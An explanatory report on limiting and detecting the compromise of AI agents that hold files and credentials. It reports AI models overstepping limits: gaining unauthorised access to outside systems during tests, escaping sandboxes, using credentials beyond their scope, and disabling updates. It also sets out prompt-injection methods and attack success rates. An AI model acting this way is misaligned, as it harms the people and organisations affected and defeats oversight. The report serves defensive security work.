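# Limiting, detecting and recovering from the compromise of AI agents that hold files and credentials

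## Agents with file and credential access, and the practice of assuming breach

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are programs for reading files, running commands or calling online services. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code edit software on a developer's machine. Personal assistants handle mail, calendars and documents. Both read text that strangers can write, and both use their user's files, accounts and keys. An agent is compromised when its actions come to serve someone other than its user.

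Security engineers have long dealt with programs and networks they cannot fully trust by assuming breach. They design a system on the premise that an attacker controls, or will control, some part of it. For agents, this means working out in advance what a compromised agent could reach, limiting that access, detecting the takeover and returning to a clean state.

### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or contact a website itself. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does this by running tools. The harness also assembles the model's input and stores the state of the session. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, therefore defines agents as hybrid systems, part AI model and part traditional software.

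The model's only input at each step is its context window, a single stretch of text with a maximum length. The window holds the harness's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the tools' output so far. The model retains nothing of the session between steps, so the harness supplies the accumulated text each time. When a session outgrows the window, harnesses commonly replace the older parts with a summary.

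Some of the text an agent reads persists between sessions. Claude Code, for instance, loads a file named CLAUDE.md when it starts, where a developer might note how to build the project or which style to follow. Such memory files save the user from repeating instructions, but if an attacker manages to write to one, the agent will also load the attacker's text in later sessions.

A connector is a program that gives an agent tools for using an outside service, such as a mail account, a database or a code-hosting site. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling tools, and developers call these MCP servers. A connector may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a user can inspect a local connector and keep it at a chosen version, whereas the operator of a remote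 one can change its behaviour at any time after the user has approved it.

### One tool call, from text to disk

Suppose a developer asks an agent to change the port number in a project's configuration file from 8000 to 8080. The harness puts the request into the context window, along with descriptions of a tool for reading files and a tool for writing them. The model then produces a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names the reading tool and gives the file's path. Nothing has happened on the machine yet, because the tool call is only a written request.

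The harness parses the text, checks it against any rules the user has set, and calls the operating system to open the file. The operating system checks whether the user account running the harness may read the file. The account has permission, so the operating system returns the contents, and the harness adds them to the context window. The model then produces a second tool call, which names the writing tool and supplies the new text. The harness may pause for the developer's approval. If the developer approves, the harness calls the operating system to write the file, the operating system checks the account's permissions again, and the file on disk changes. The harness reports success to the model, which writes a closing message for the developer.

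When an agent edits a file, the operating system checks only the account's permissions. It does not check whether the developer wanted the edit or whether a web page prompted the model to make it. Desktop operating systems attach most permissions to the logged-in user, and a program that this user starts inherits them. Engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power that a program has because it runs as a given user, without anyone having granted it for the task.

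A text editor has the same authority, and few people worry about it. Coding agents have a practical need for it because they have to run compilers, package installers and version-control programs, which look for the user's settings and keys in their usual places. Anthropic says that coding agents would be of limited use without access to files, the command line and the network. At launch, Claude Code could read freely but needed the user's approval to write, run commands or use the network. The harness enforced this rule, but the operating system would have allowed all of these actions without approval.

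Keys extend the agent's authority beyond the machine. A bearer credential is a string of characters that a service accepts from whoever presents it. Access tokens for code-hosting sites usually work this way. Some cloud keys sign requests instead of being sent with them, but a thief who copies such a key can still use it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) similarly defined a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket whose presentation counts as proof that the holder may use the object it names. A modern token is hard to guess but easy to copy, and it often sits in an ordinary file. An agent that can read the file can use the token or send it to someone else to use.

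### Prompt injection

A user asks an agent to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. Near the bottom, the page's author has written that any AI summarising the recipe should finish by praising the weather in Lisbon, and the agent's summary does so. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads and the model follows them. This example is harmless, but an instruction to read a key and post it somewhere would arrive in the same way.

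Kim and colleagues call this form indirect because the attacker only alters something the agent will later retrieve and never deals with the agent itself. In the direct form, the attacker gets the text into the user's input, for example by persuading the user to paste it. Attackers can also hide instructions in the name or description of a tool, which the harness loads into the context window before the agent starts work.

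Checking the software does not remove the problem. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then, working as designed, loads a README (a project's introductory file) that contains malicious instructions into the model's context. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, stresses that the agent carries out those instructions with the user's privileges while the user sees nothing of the attack.

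A model cannot simply ignore instructions that come from a web page. The harness has a record of where each piece of text came from, but the model receives the user's request and the page as one sequence and runs the same computation over all of it. Harnesses insert markers to label the parts, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a document's. This helps a good deal, but the markers are also input, and the weight the model gives them is only a tendency it learned in training. Current language models have no equivalent of the separate channels that let a programmer send a database a command and its data so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

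Better labels alone would not solve a further problem, which is that users often want the agent to follow instructions it finds in a file. An ordinary request such as "Set this project up the way its README describes" turns a stranger's text into legitimate instructions, but only as far as the user would have wanted. Training can improve the model's guess about how far that is, but as Anthropic says of its own model-level defences, they shape what an agent tends to do without changing what it is able to do.

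### An example laptop

It helps to have one concrete case to return to. The example laptop is an invented developer's machine. Its agent reaches:

- one repository, meaning a project's files together with their history
- a production cloud key, which works on the systems that serve real customers
- a token that can push, that is, upload changes, to 12 repositories
- a memory file
- the open internet

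In their survey, Kim and colleagues rate agent designs on seven scales of flexibility, and this agent sits at the most flexible end of several of them. It takes in arbitrary outside data, can change things as well as read them, and keeps its memory across sessions. If the model also chooses its own sequence of steps, as it does in most coding agents, the agent is at the flexible end of another scale too. Kim and colleagues argue that more flexibility generally means less security, because every added freedom gives an attacker another place to intervene. Their argument is qualitative, and the scales do not yield a risk figure for a particular machine. The laptop's setup is an ordinary one, which a developer could create by installing an agent and changing nothing else.

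### Least privilege and confinement

The conventional remedies are much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on protecting stored information from unauthorised use or modification lists eight design principles. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused. Another is fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. They credit this idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

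On the example laptop, a task that changes one file in one repository needs push access to at most that repository. The token gives the agent push access to at least 11 repositories that the task doesn't require, and the task doesn't require the production key at all.

The same paper discusses a fallback called compromise recording, in which a mechanism that cannot prevent a breach reliably records that one has happened. The paper doubts that this works well for computers. A burglar who forces a flimsy cabinet leaves visible damage, but an intruder in a computer system may be able to undo the damage and erase the record. This objection applies with some force to an agent that can edit its own session logs.

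Least privilege limits what a program can access, but it does not settle what the program may do with data it legitimately holds. Lampson (1973) had addressed that question two years earlier in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer who must give private data to a service written by somebody else and wants to make sure that it does not pass the data to the service's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, which the customer can see, a leak generally leaves no evidence.

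Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as files and messages, and moves on to ingenious ones. A service could encode data in the bill it sends. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that another program could read the signal from the machine's speed. He called this last type of path a covert channel because nobody had intended it to carry information at all.

Under his rules for preventing leaks, a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. It must also call no other program, though he thought a milder rule was more practical, in which any program it calls must be trusted or confined as well. The customer must determine everything the program puts into its remaining channels, including the bill.

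The example laptop easily fails these tests. Its memory file lets the agent keep information between sessions, and the programs the agent runs inherit its access. The agent can also send data over the open internet, so it doesn't need a covert channel. Even a much tighter setup would leave a channel like Lampson's bill, because a coding agent has to deliver code, and that code can carry other information. Lampson worried about a service whose author might be dishonest, whereas an agent's author may be honest and the hostile instructions may arrive later, in the data. His rules still apply because they constrain the program whatever its author's motives.

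### Segmentation and zero trust

Organisations with many machines faced a related problem because, for a long time, they put their main network defences at the edge. Anyone who got past the edge could move between machines more or less freely, which security engineers call lateral movement. Segmentation limits this by dividing the network into parts and controlling the traffic between them. CISA (2025), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, recommends a fine-grained version, microsegmentation, because it limits lateral movement and makes small groups of resources easier to monitor. Guidance from the US Department of Defense includes segmentation in a model that assumes breaches occur within the network.

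That model is zero trust, and the standard description of its principles is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Zero Trust Architecture* traces the idea through a Defense Department strategy called "black core" and the Jericho Forum, which argued in 2004 against trusting a machine because of its place on the network. John Kindervag later coined the name at the research firm Forrester.

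The central idea is the implicit trust zone, the area behind a checkpoint where everyone is trusted because they passed it. Rose and colleagues compare it to the boarding area of an airport. Zero trust moves checkpoints closer to the things they guard to make each zone as small as possible. A policy component decides on each request, and an enforcement component opens or closes the connection accordingly. The organisation grants access to a resource for one session, with only the privileges the task needs, and access to one resource does not give access to another.

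If the compromised agent on the example laptop uses the production key, its request may well pass zero trust checks, because it comes from the developer's own machine and carries a valid credential. Zero trust does allow finer distinctions. Rose and colleagues define the subject of a request as a combination of user, application and device, and they allow policies to consider departures from normal behaviour. But the cloud service would need a way to distinguish the agent from the developer, and a shared key does not provide one. Anthropic treats agent identity as an open question. An agent might have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and the eventual answer may be a blend of the two.

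### Assume breach as a working practice

Zero trust describes how to build a system, and Microsoft's assume-breach programme adds the habit of rehearsing for that system's failure. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) announced the programme to customers as a practice the company had already followed for years. According to the company's documentation, engineers who assume breach place little trust in any application, service, user identity or network, whether or not the company owns it, and act as though an attacker already controlled it. The documentation says Microsoft adopted the strategy because it had seen many organisations suffer breaches despite everything they did to prevent them, not because its own cloud services had been breached.

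A full-time red team attacks the live infrastructure with the methods of real adversaries and without warning the engineers who run it. Microsoft says that the red team does not deliberately target customers' data. A separate blue team has to detect the attacks and respond, without knowing whether colleagues or criminals caused a given alarm. The blue team gathers evidence, recognises it as a sign of compromise, alerts the engineers concerned, sorts the alerts, works out how far the breach extends, plans how to contain or evict the intruder, and then carries out the plan and recovers. After each exercise the two teams tell each other everything.

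This practice costs money that could have been spent on prevention. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, suggests that customers consider what they might gain by devoting more of their resources to detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable assets. Neither Shinder nor the company's documentation gives figures for how much the practice speeds up a response. The reasoning is sound enough without them, though they would be useful.

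Incident response, the organised handling of a breach, has moved in the same direction. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of NIST's guidance on the subject and replaces an earlier handbook on incident handling. It ties incident response to all six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and NIST (2025) says that each plays a vital part. For the example laptop, this means that a fair amount of the response happens before the incident. Someone has to list the credentials that the agent can reach while the list is still trustworthy, and save a clean copy of the memory file before an attacker has had the chance to write to it.

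## What it means to assume an agent is compromised, and why

Whether an agent counts as compromised depends only on whom its actions serve, so the definition covers attacks on the model, the harness and the text the agent reads. Some borderline cases need to be resolved.

An agent that reads a hostile web page and carries on with its work is not compromised. Neither is an agent that does harm on its own user's instructions, which Anthropic treats as a separate risk. Kim and colleagues describe a harder case, malicious data injection, in which the attacker plants a false value and no instructions. If the value is a bank account number on an invoice, the agent pays the attacker while doing exactly what its user asked. The agent counts as compromised for that payment, even though the model and the harness worked properly and a filter for planted instructions would have found none.

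The word "user" is also ambiguous when an organisation runs one agent for many people, and the interests that count are the organisation's. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies describe an agent that installs patches and can write to any file on company machines. Someone in the company but outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent obeyed the person typing but acted against the organisation. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because someone with little authority has used the agent's greater authority.

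### Four routes to compromise

Prompt injection through web pages, mail and files requires the least from an attacker, who only has to place text where the agent will find it.

An attacker can also get the user to deliver the instructions, by sending a plausible message with a prompt to paste, as Anthropic's own testers did to an employee in February 2026. Defences inside the model depend on detecting a conflict between the user's wishes and the instructions in a document, and there is no such conflict when the user has pasted the hostile text.

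An attacker may also tamper with the software around the model, such as by publishing a trojanised extension for a coding agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn of tool squatting, in which a malicious tool has a name similar to a legitimate tool's. Tampered software can run the attacker's commands without going through the model, so even a model that resists every prompt injection gives no protection against this.

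Finally, a model can do harm that nobody asked for. This strains the definition because the actions may not serve any outsider. It still belongs with the other routes because the agent is using its user's access to do something the user did not want. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases of this kind that it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

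Newer Claude models appear less likely to use files or credentials from outside their sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) leaves out mere attempts and gives lower rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series. Neither set of rates estimates how often this happens in everyday work.

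Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a backdoor trained into the model, a poisoned memory entry, a malicious plug-in and a transient prompt injection can all produce identical tool calls, yet they need different evidence and remedies. Replacing the model leaves a malicious plug-in in place, and a memory entry that the agent wrote after reading a hostile email remains after the email is deleted.

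### Honest error

An agent that makes an honest error is still working for its user but gets something wrong, for example by misreading a path and deleting the wrong folder. The line between honest error and unprompted harm is blurred. ASD's ACSC and its partners imagine an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots, which is arguably a harmful way of obeying its instructions.

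The distinction between error and compromise matters for defence because an attacker acts deliberately. A confused agent on the example laptop might well delete a file, but it is unlikely to find the production key, disguise it and send it to a stranger. An attacker who controls the agent will go for whatever is most valuable and may try to hide the evidence.

Controls that limit what an agent can do work against both mistakes and attackers. If the laptop's token could push to only one repository, neither a mistaken agent nor an attacker could use it to damage the other 11. Backups that the agent cannot write to also help in both cases, though less against an attacker, because restoring a file undoes a deletion but not the copying of a key. Other controls are more specialised. A filter for planted instructions does not stop an agent from misreading a path. McKerchar notes a similar gap in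 software that watches a machine for malicious behaviour, because nothing about a mistaken deletion command is malicious.

### The argument for assuming compromise

The argument has four premises, each of which can be doubted separately: prevention misses some attacks; the agent holds its user's authority; limits outside the model hold even when an attacker steers the model; and the burden of those limits is acceptable. The first two imply that attacks will sometimes cause harm if prevention is the only safeguard. The other two imply that limits outside the model can reduce that harm without being too burdensome.

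### Prevention misses some attacks

The best evidence on add-on defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success near zero. Ten address prompt injection, and the other two address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules. Some of the defences reword or repeat the prompt, some retrain the model, some add a filter, and some hide a secret check that hostile text should disturb.

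The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed a hostile text, scored the defended system's reaction, and kept and revised the promising candidates. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the attack was allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. But in the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 14 to 46 against defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences, and the most resistant filter still let through 71% of attacks.

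More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the automated search attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. McKerchar cites the human result as a 100% bypass rate, which is true only of the participants taken together. Most individual submissions failed, and against the GPT-5 models fewer than 3% succeeded in any challenge.

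The design favours the attacker. In the filter tests, for example, the search had access to the filter's confidence score. This is a good way to test whether a determined attacker can break a defence, but the results are weak evidence of how often an attack from a stranger's web page will succeed. The underlying models date from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better.

In Anthropic's figures from May 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Claude models had little room left to improve on that benchmark, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, so Anthropic, Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes built a harder one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The last three rows of the table come from the newer benchmark,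 so their rates are not comparable with those above them. The final column is calculated from the single-attempt rate. The figures for the oldest model and for OpenAI's come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent | Source |
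|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% | TechFeed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% | Schneier |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

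Even a 0.1% attack success rate matters when an agent reads a lot of hostile text. If each of 1,000 hostile items had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

The problem with this calculation is that it assumes the attempts are independent. For 100 attempts it gives 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, whereas Anthropic reports 5–6%, even though the attackers could learn from each failure. Rounding alone could explain this gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. But rounding cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.5, where the calculation predicts 99% after 100 attempts and the test found 63%. The calculation's prediction is too high in every row of the table.

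The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose, for illustration, that 7% of scenarios are breakable at 1.4% per attempt and the rest never break. The average single-attempt rate is then 0.1%. After 100 attempts the attacker has broken 5.3% of all scenarios, close to the reported figure, and after 1,000 attempts only 7%, because every breakable scenario has already been broken. So 63% is not a forecast for any particular user. The risk is much higher for someone whose setup resembles a weak scenario and lower for most others, and it is hard to know in advance which group a user is in. Failures may also cluster across users, since an attack text that works on one agent may work on others with the same model and a similar harness.

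Some impressive recent results support sceptics of the premise. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Real attacks are also rarer than the research suggests. McKerchar concedes that the best-known examples are demonstrations, but a Google study found malicious injections on public web pages and a 32% rise in attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

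Zero successes in 129 scenarios is good evidence, but it is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, and they are not. Results also transfer badly between settings. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the earlier Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a coding environment. On a graphical interface, it succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Schneier thinks preventing injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The premise still holds as a claim that some attacks will succeed, but it is weaker than it was in 2025.

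### The agent holds its user's authority

The example laptop is typical, and agents are gaining more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

The premise describes agents as people commonly install them, but an agent can instead have its own account with a few narrow permissions, and some already do. When Claude runs code inside the claude.ai chat service, for example, it does so in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Whoever narrows an agent's authority in this way has already designed for compromise, so these agents are not an argument against assuming it.

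### Limits outside the model hold when an attacker steers it

The wording of a web page has no effect on an operating system's permission check. An injected instruction can make the model request the production key, but the request fails if the key is not in the sandbox. It fails regardless of what caused it, so the same limit covers every route of compromise that acts through the model. The limit also covers a tampered plug-in, provided the plug-in runs inside the boundary.

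Anthropic's experience broadly supports this. Across its products, the established isolation tools held, but components it wrote itself failed, including a proxy that filtered outgoing traffic.

The most serious doubt is that a boundary that stops ordinary malware may not hold an agent that can discover new flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Limits also do not protect what the agent needs for its task. McKerchar observes that a sandbox will not stop a leak if the agent legitimately holds a secret and has an internet connection. Limits hold against persuasion, but they can still fail because of a software flaw, and they protect only what the agent has not been given.

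### The cost is bearable

Some limits take almost no effort, such as removing a key that no current task uses, and some even save effort. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox already made safe. Limits also contain the damage from honest errors, which justifies part of the effort they take even if no attack comes.

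Preventive defences can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the benchmark's tasks without a defence and 39% with either of two filters.

However, McKerchar reports that pilot programmes fail when organisations constrain agents until they are useless, and that the most useful agents read private data, take in outside material and act on both. A strict list of permitted websites prevents a research agent from doing its job. Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic's customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contained the company's Cowork assistant. None of these sources measures the productivity lost to containment, so the premise is well supported for limits that barely reduce an agent's usefulness, but largely a matter of judgement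 for strict ones.

### Separating planning from untrusted data

A rival view is that better architecture could make injection harmless, so there would be no need to assume compromise. Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. In it, a privileged model receives only the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Anna's last email. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the email, extract the address and send the report. The quarantined model extracts the address. Hostile text in the email cannot add a step, because the privileged model never reads the email. But the text can still change the extracted address, and the report would then go to the attacker. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, isolation protects the plan but not the data that flows through it.

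CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, addresses this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a restricted program, and a separate interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks those labels against a policy before every tool call. The interpreter could therefore refuse to send a confidential report to an address that came from an untrusted email.

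Researchers disagree about how much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. Nasr and colleagues did not test designs of this kind because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, but they add that the designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Some coding tasks do not suit these designs because an agent that is setting up a project from its README, or fixing whatever a failed test reveals, cannot write its whole plan before reading that text.

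In 2026, McKerchar found neither pattern in any mainstream harness, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which tracks information flow to block injection, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Even if every agent used CaMeL, much of the problem would remain. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so if the user pastes in a hostile prompt, the plan will follow it. It also trusts its interpreter, which is part of the harness that an attacker might tamper with. And it trusts the privileged model not to misbehave unprompted, although the policy checks would catch some of that misbehavior. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore presents it as a complement to sandboxing. CaMeL is better understood as an unusually precise limit outside the model than as a replacement for such limits.

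### What the joint government guidance recommends

ASD's ACSC published its guidance on 1 May 2026 with the American agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They write that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

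Much of the agencies' detailed advice applies familiar security practice to agents. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and short-lived credentials that cover only the task. It should not be able to write to logs or change its own privileges. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Organisations should be able to return an agent to a known-good state and should rehearse their response to a compromise. To help prevent compromise, the agencies also recommend injection filters and adversarial testing.

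The six agencies illustrate their guidance with invented scenarios and give no measurements of how much each control helps, so the guidance rests on their judgement. Their guidance on access is much stricter than current practice. An organisation that followed it literally could not give an agent the laptop's production key, or the power over internal services that Anthropic now routinely grants Claude.

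## How to work out what a compromised agent can reach

The blast radius of a compromised agent is everything it could read, change, destroy or spend before someone stops it, including what it reaches indirectly. One way to work this out is to draw a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are files, credentials, services, programs and other agents. An edge from one node to another means that control of the first gives access to the second. The blast radius is every node you can reach from the agent by following edges. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in language-model agents, describes graph methods that use much the same definition.

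Once the graph exists, finding the blast radius is mechanical. The analyst lists everything the agent can access directly, adds whatever control of each item opens up, and repeats until a full pass adds nothing new. Drawing the graph is harder, because if the analyst forgets an edge, the search misses everything reachable only through it.

Links between agents are easy to forget. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates technical links, such as a shared credential, from links of persuasion, in which a compromised agent asks another agent to do something and the second agent does it using its own permissions. The paper gives each such request a probability of acceptance. A cautious analyst would assume that the second agent accepts.

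*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each agent in a chain passes on only part of its own permissions and budget, a sub-agent's blast radius never exceeds its parent's. But if the parent believes whatever the sub-agent reports, a compromised sub-agent may still persuade the parent to act for it. Anthropic warns of this risk in systems that trust a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results.

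### Attack surface, permissions and reach

An agent's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can get in, mainly the text it reads and the software around it. An agent that reads arbitrary web pages but can write only to an empty scratch folder has a large attack surface and a small blast radius. The blast radius can also be large when the attack surface is small, as with an agent that reads only its owner's typed requests but holds a production key. The probability of compromise depends on the attack surface and on how well the model resists attacks. A better model lowers that probability but doesn't change what the agent can reach if it is compromised.

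A list of granted permissions is closer to the blast radius but still understates it. The computer scientist Mark Miller distinguished permission, which is direct access to something, from authority, which includes the effects a program can cause through others. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both. For example, an agent allowed to start a backup tool that copies any file on request has authority over every file, even though its permission list includes only the tool.

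A compromised agent's authority through a tool depends on what the tool will do. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticise analyses that consider only the access graph's arrangement, which had led to supposed proofs that some systems could not revoke access. This is a reason to draw an edge only where control of one thing gives access to the next. For example, if a broker holds a database key but will run only one fixed query, the agent can use the broker to run that query but gets no other access to the database.

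An agent can reach more than its settings suggest. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and worked out which were possible in 13 configurations of three coding agents. In OpenCode, one of the three, Plan mode blocks the ordinary file-editing tool but allowed the same 537 outcomes as the full Build mode, because the agent kept its command line and could also hand work to other agents that had one. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line and allowed only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the program's other modes.

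Logs are a poor guide to what a compromised agent can reach. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent exercises from the authority it was granted and from what its active credentials can reach. Logs record only the authority exercised, so they omit any key the agent has never used, even though an attacker could use it tomorrow.

### Counting the example laptop

The example laptop needs a few more invented details before anyone can count what its agent reaches. Its edges are as follows:

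- The agent directly reaches the working copy of one repository, the memory file, the cloud key, the push token and the open internet.
- The cloud key opens three production services: the customer database, a file store and the backups.
- The push token opens 12 repositories on the code-hosting site.
- One of those 12, which is not the one the agent is working on, feeds a deployment pipeline, a program that automatically installs whatever anyone pushes there.
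- The pipeline has its own credential, which opens the database and the file store but not the backups.

The agent reaches five nodes directly. The key adds three, the token adds 12 and the pipeline itself counts as one more, for a total of 21. The pipeline's edges lead to no new nodes, because the key already opens the same services. The memory file leads back to the agent in later sessions, which may prolong a compromise but adds no node. The open internet, meaning every address other than the code-hosting site and the cloud provider, counts as one node.

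The table removes one edge at a time and counts again.

| Edge removed | What drops out | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21 |
| Agent to push token | Token, 12 repositories, pipeline | 7 |
| Agent to cloud key | Key, backups | 19 |
| Token to the repository with the pipeline | That repository, pipeline | 19 |
| Token to any other repository | That repository | 20 |
| Agent to working copy, memory file or internet | That node | 20 |
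| Repository to pipeline | Pipeline | 20 |
| Key to backups | Backups | 20 |
| Key to database or file store | Nothing | 21 |
| Pipeline to database or file store | Nothing | 21 |

Taking away the token removes 14 of the 21 nodes. Narrowing the cloud key so that it no longer opens the database removes none, because an attacker can still reach the database by pushing hostile code to the repository that has the pipeline.

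Cuts can also remove more nodes from the agent's reach when combined than they do separately. Taking the key away from the agent removes two nodes and disconnecting the pipeline removes one, but doing both removes five, because the agent then has no route to the database or the file store either. Matsuoka calls a set of controls that blocks every route to the damage a cut set, and argues for choosing defences that form one rather than blocking a single favoured route.

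The developer probably can't remove the token, because the job involves pushing code. Replacing it with one that opens only the current repository would leave nine nodes reachable, which is nearly as good as removing it. Overly broad tokens are common enough that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses as its running example a coding assistant whose GitHub token also covers every other repository.

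A simple graph like this does not show that following some edges requires two things at once. To open the database, the agent needs both the key and a network connection. In a sandbox with no network access, it could therefore reach only the four nodes on the laptop.

### Four kinds of harm, and time

The count treats all access alike, which is good enough for finding routes but not for judging damage. Access can allow four kinds of harm: disclosure (an attacker reads data), alteration (the attacker changes it), destruction (the attacker deletes data or stops a service) and spending (the attacker uses up the owner's money). A key that can only read the customer database allows only disclosure. Anthropic's Cowork assistant can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion, which roughly separates the first three harms, although overwriting a file also destroys what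 was in it.

The backups are only one of the 21 nodes, but they deserve extra attention because if the cloud key can delete both the database and its backups, the loss is permanent. Matsuoka notes more generally that if an agent's credentials can also alter the backups, restoring from them may fail or bring the contamination back.

Unauthorized spending is the easiest harm to overlook. GitGuardian (2026), which sells software for finding leaked secrets, describes a since-patched flaw in Claude Code that sent the user's Anthropic key to an attacker if the user merely opened a malicious repository. The attacker could then use the model at the victim's expense for as long as the key worked.

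These harms grow at different speeds. If an attacker rents cloud machines at $300 an hour, the bill reaches $3,000 after 10 hours and $18,000 after a 60-hour weekend. Disclosure may be complete within minutes, and nobody can undo it. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a Help Net Security article written in GitGuardian's voice, describes an intrusion that Microsoft documented, in which an attacker's agent searched public code, found an application's secret and signed in with it. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from a vault of cloud keys.

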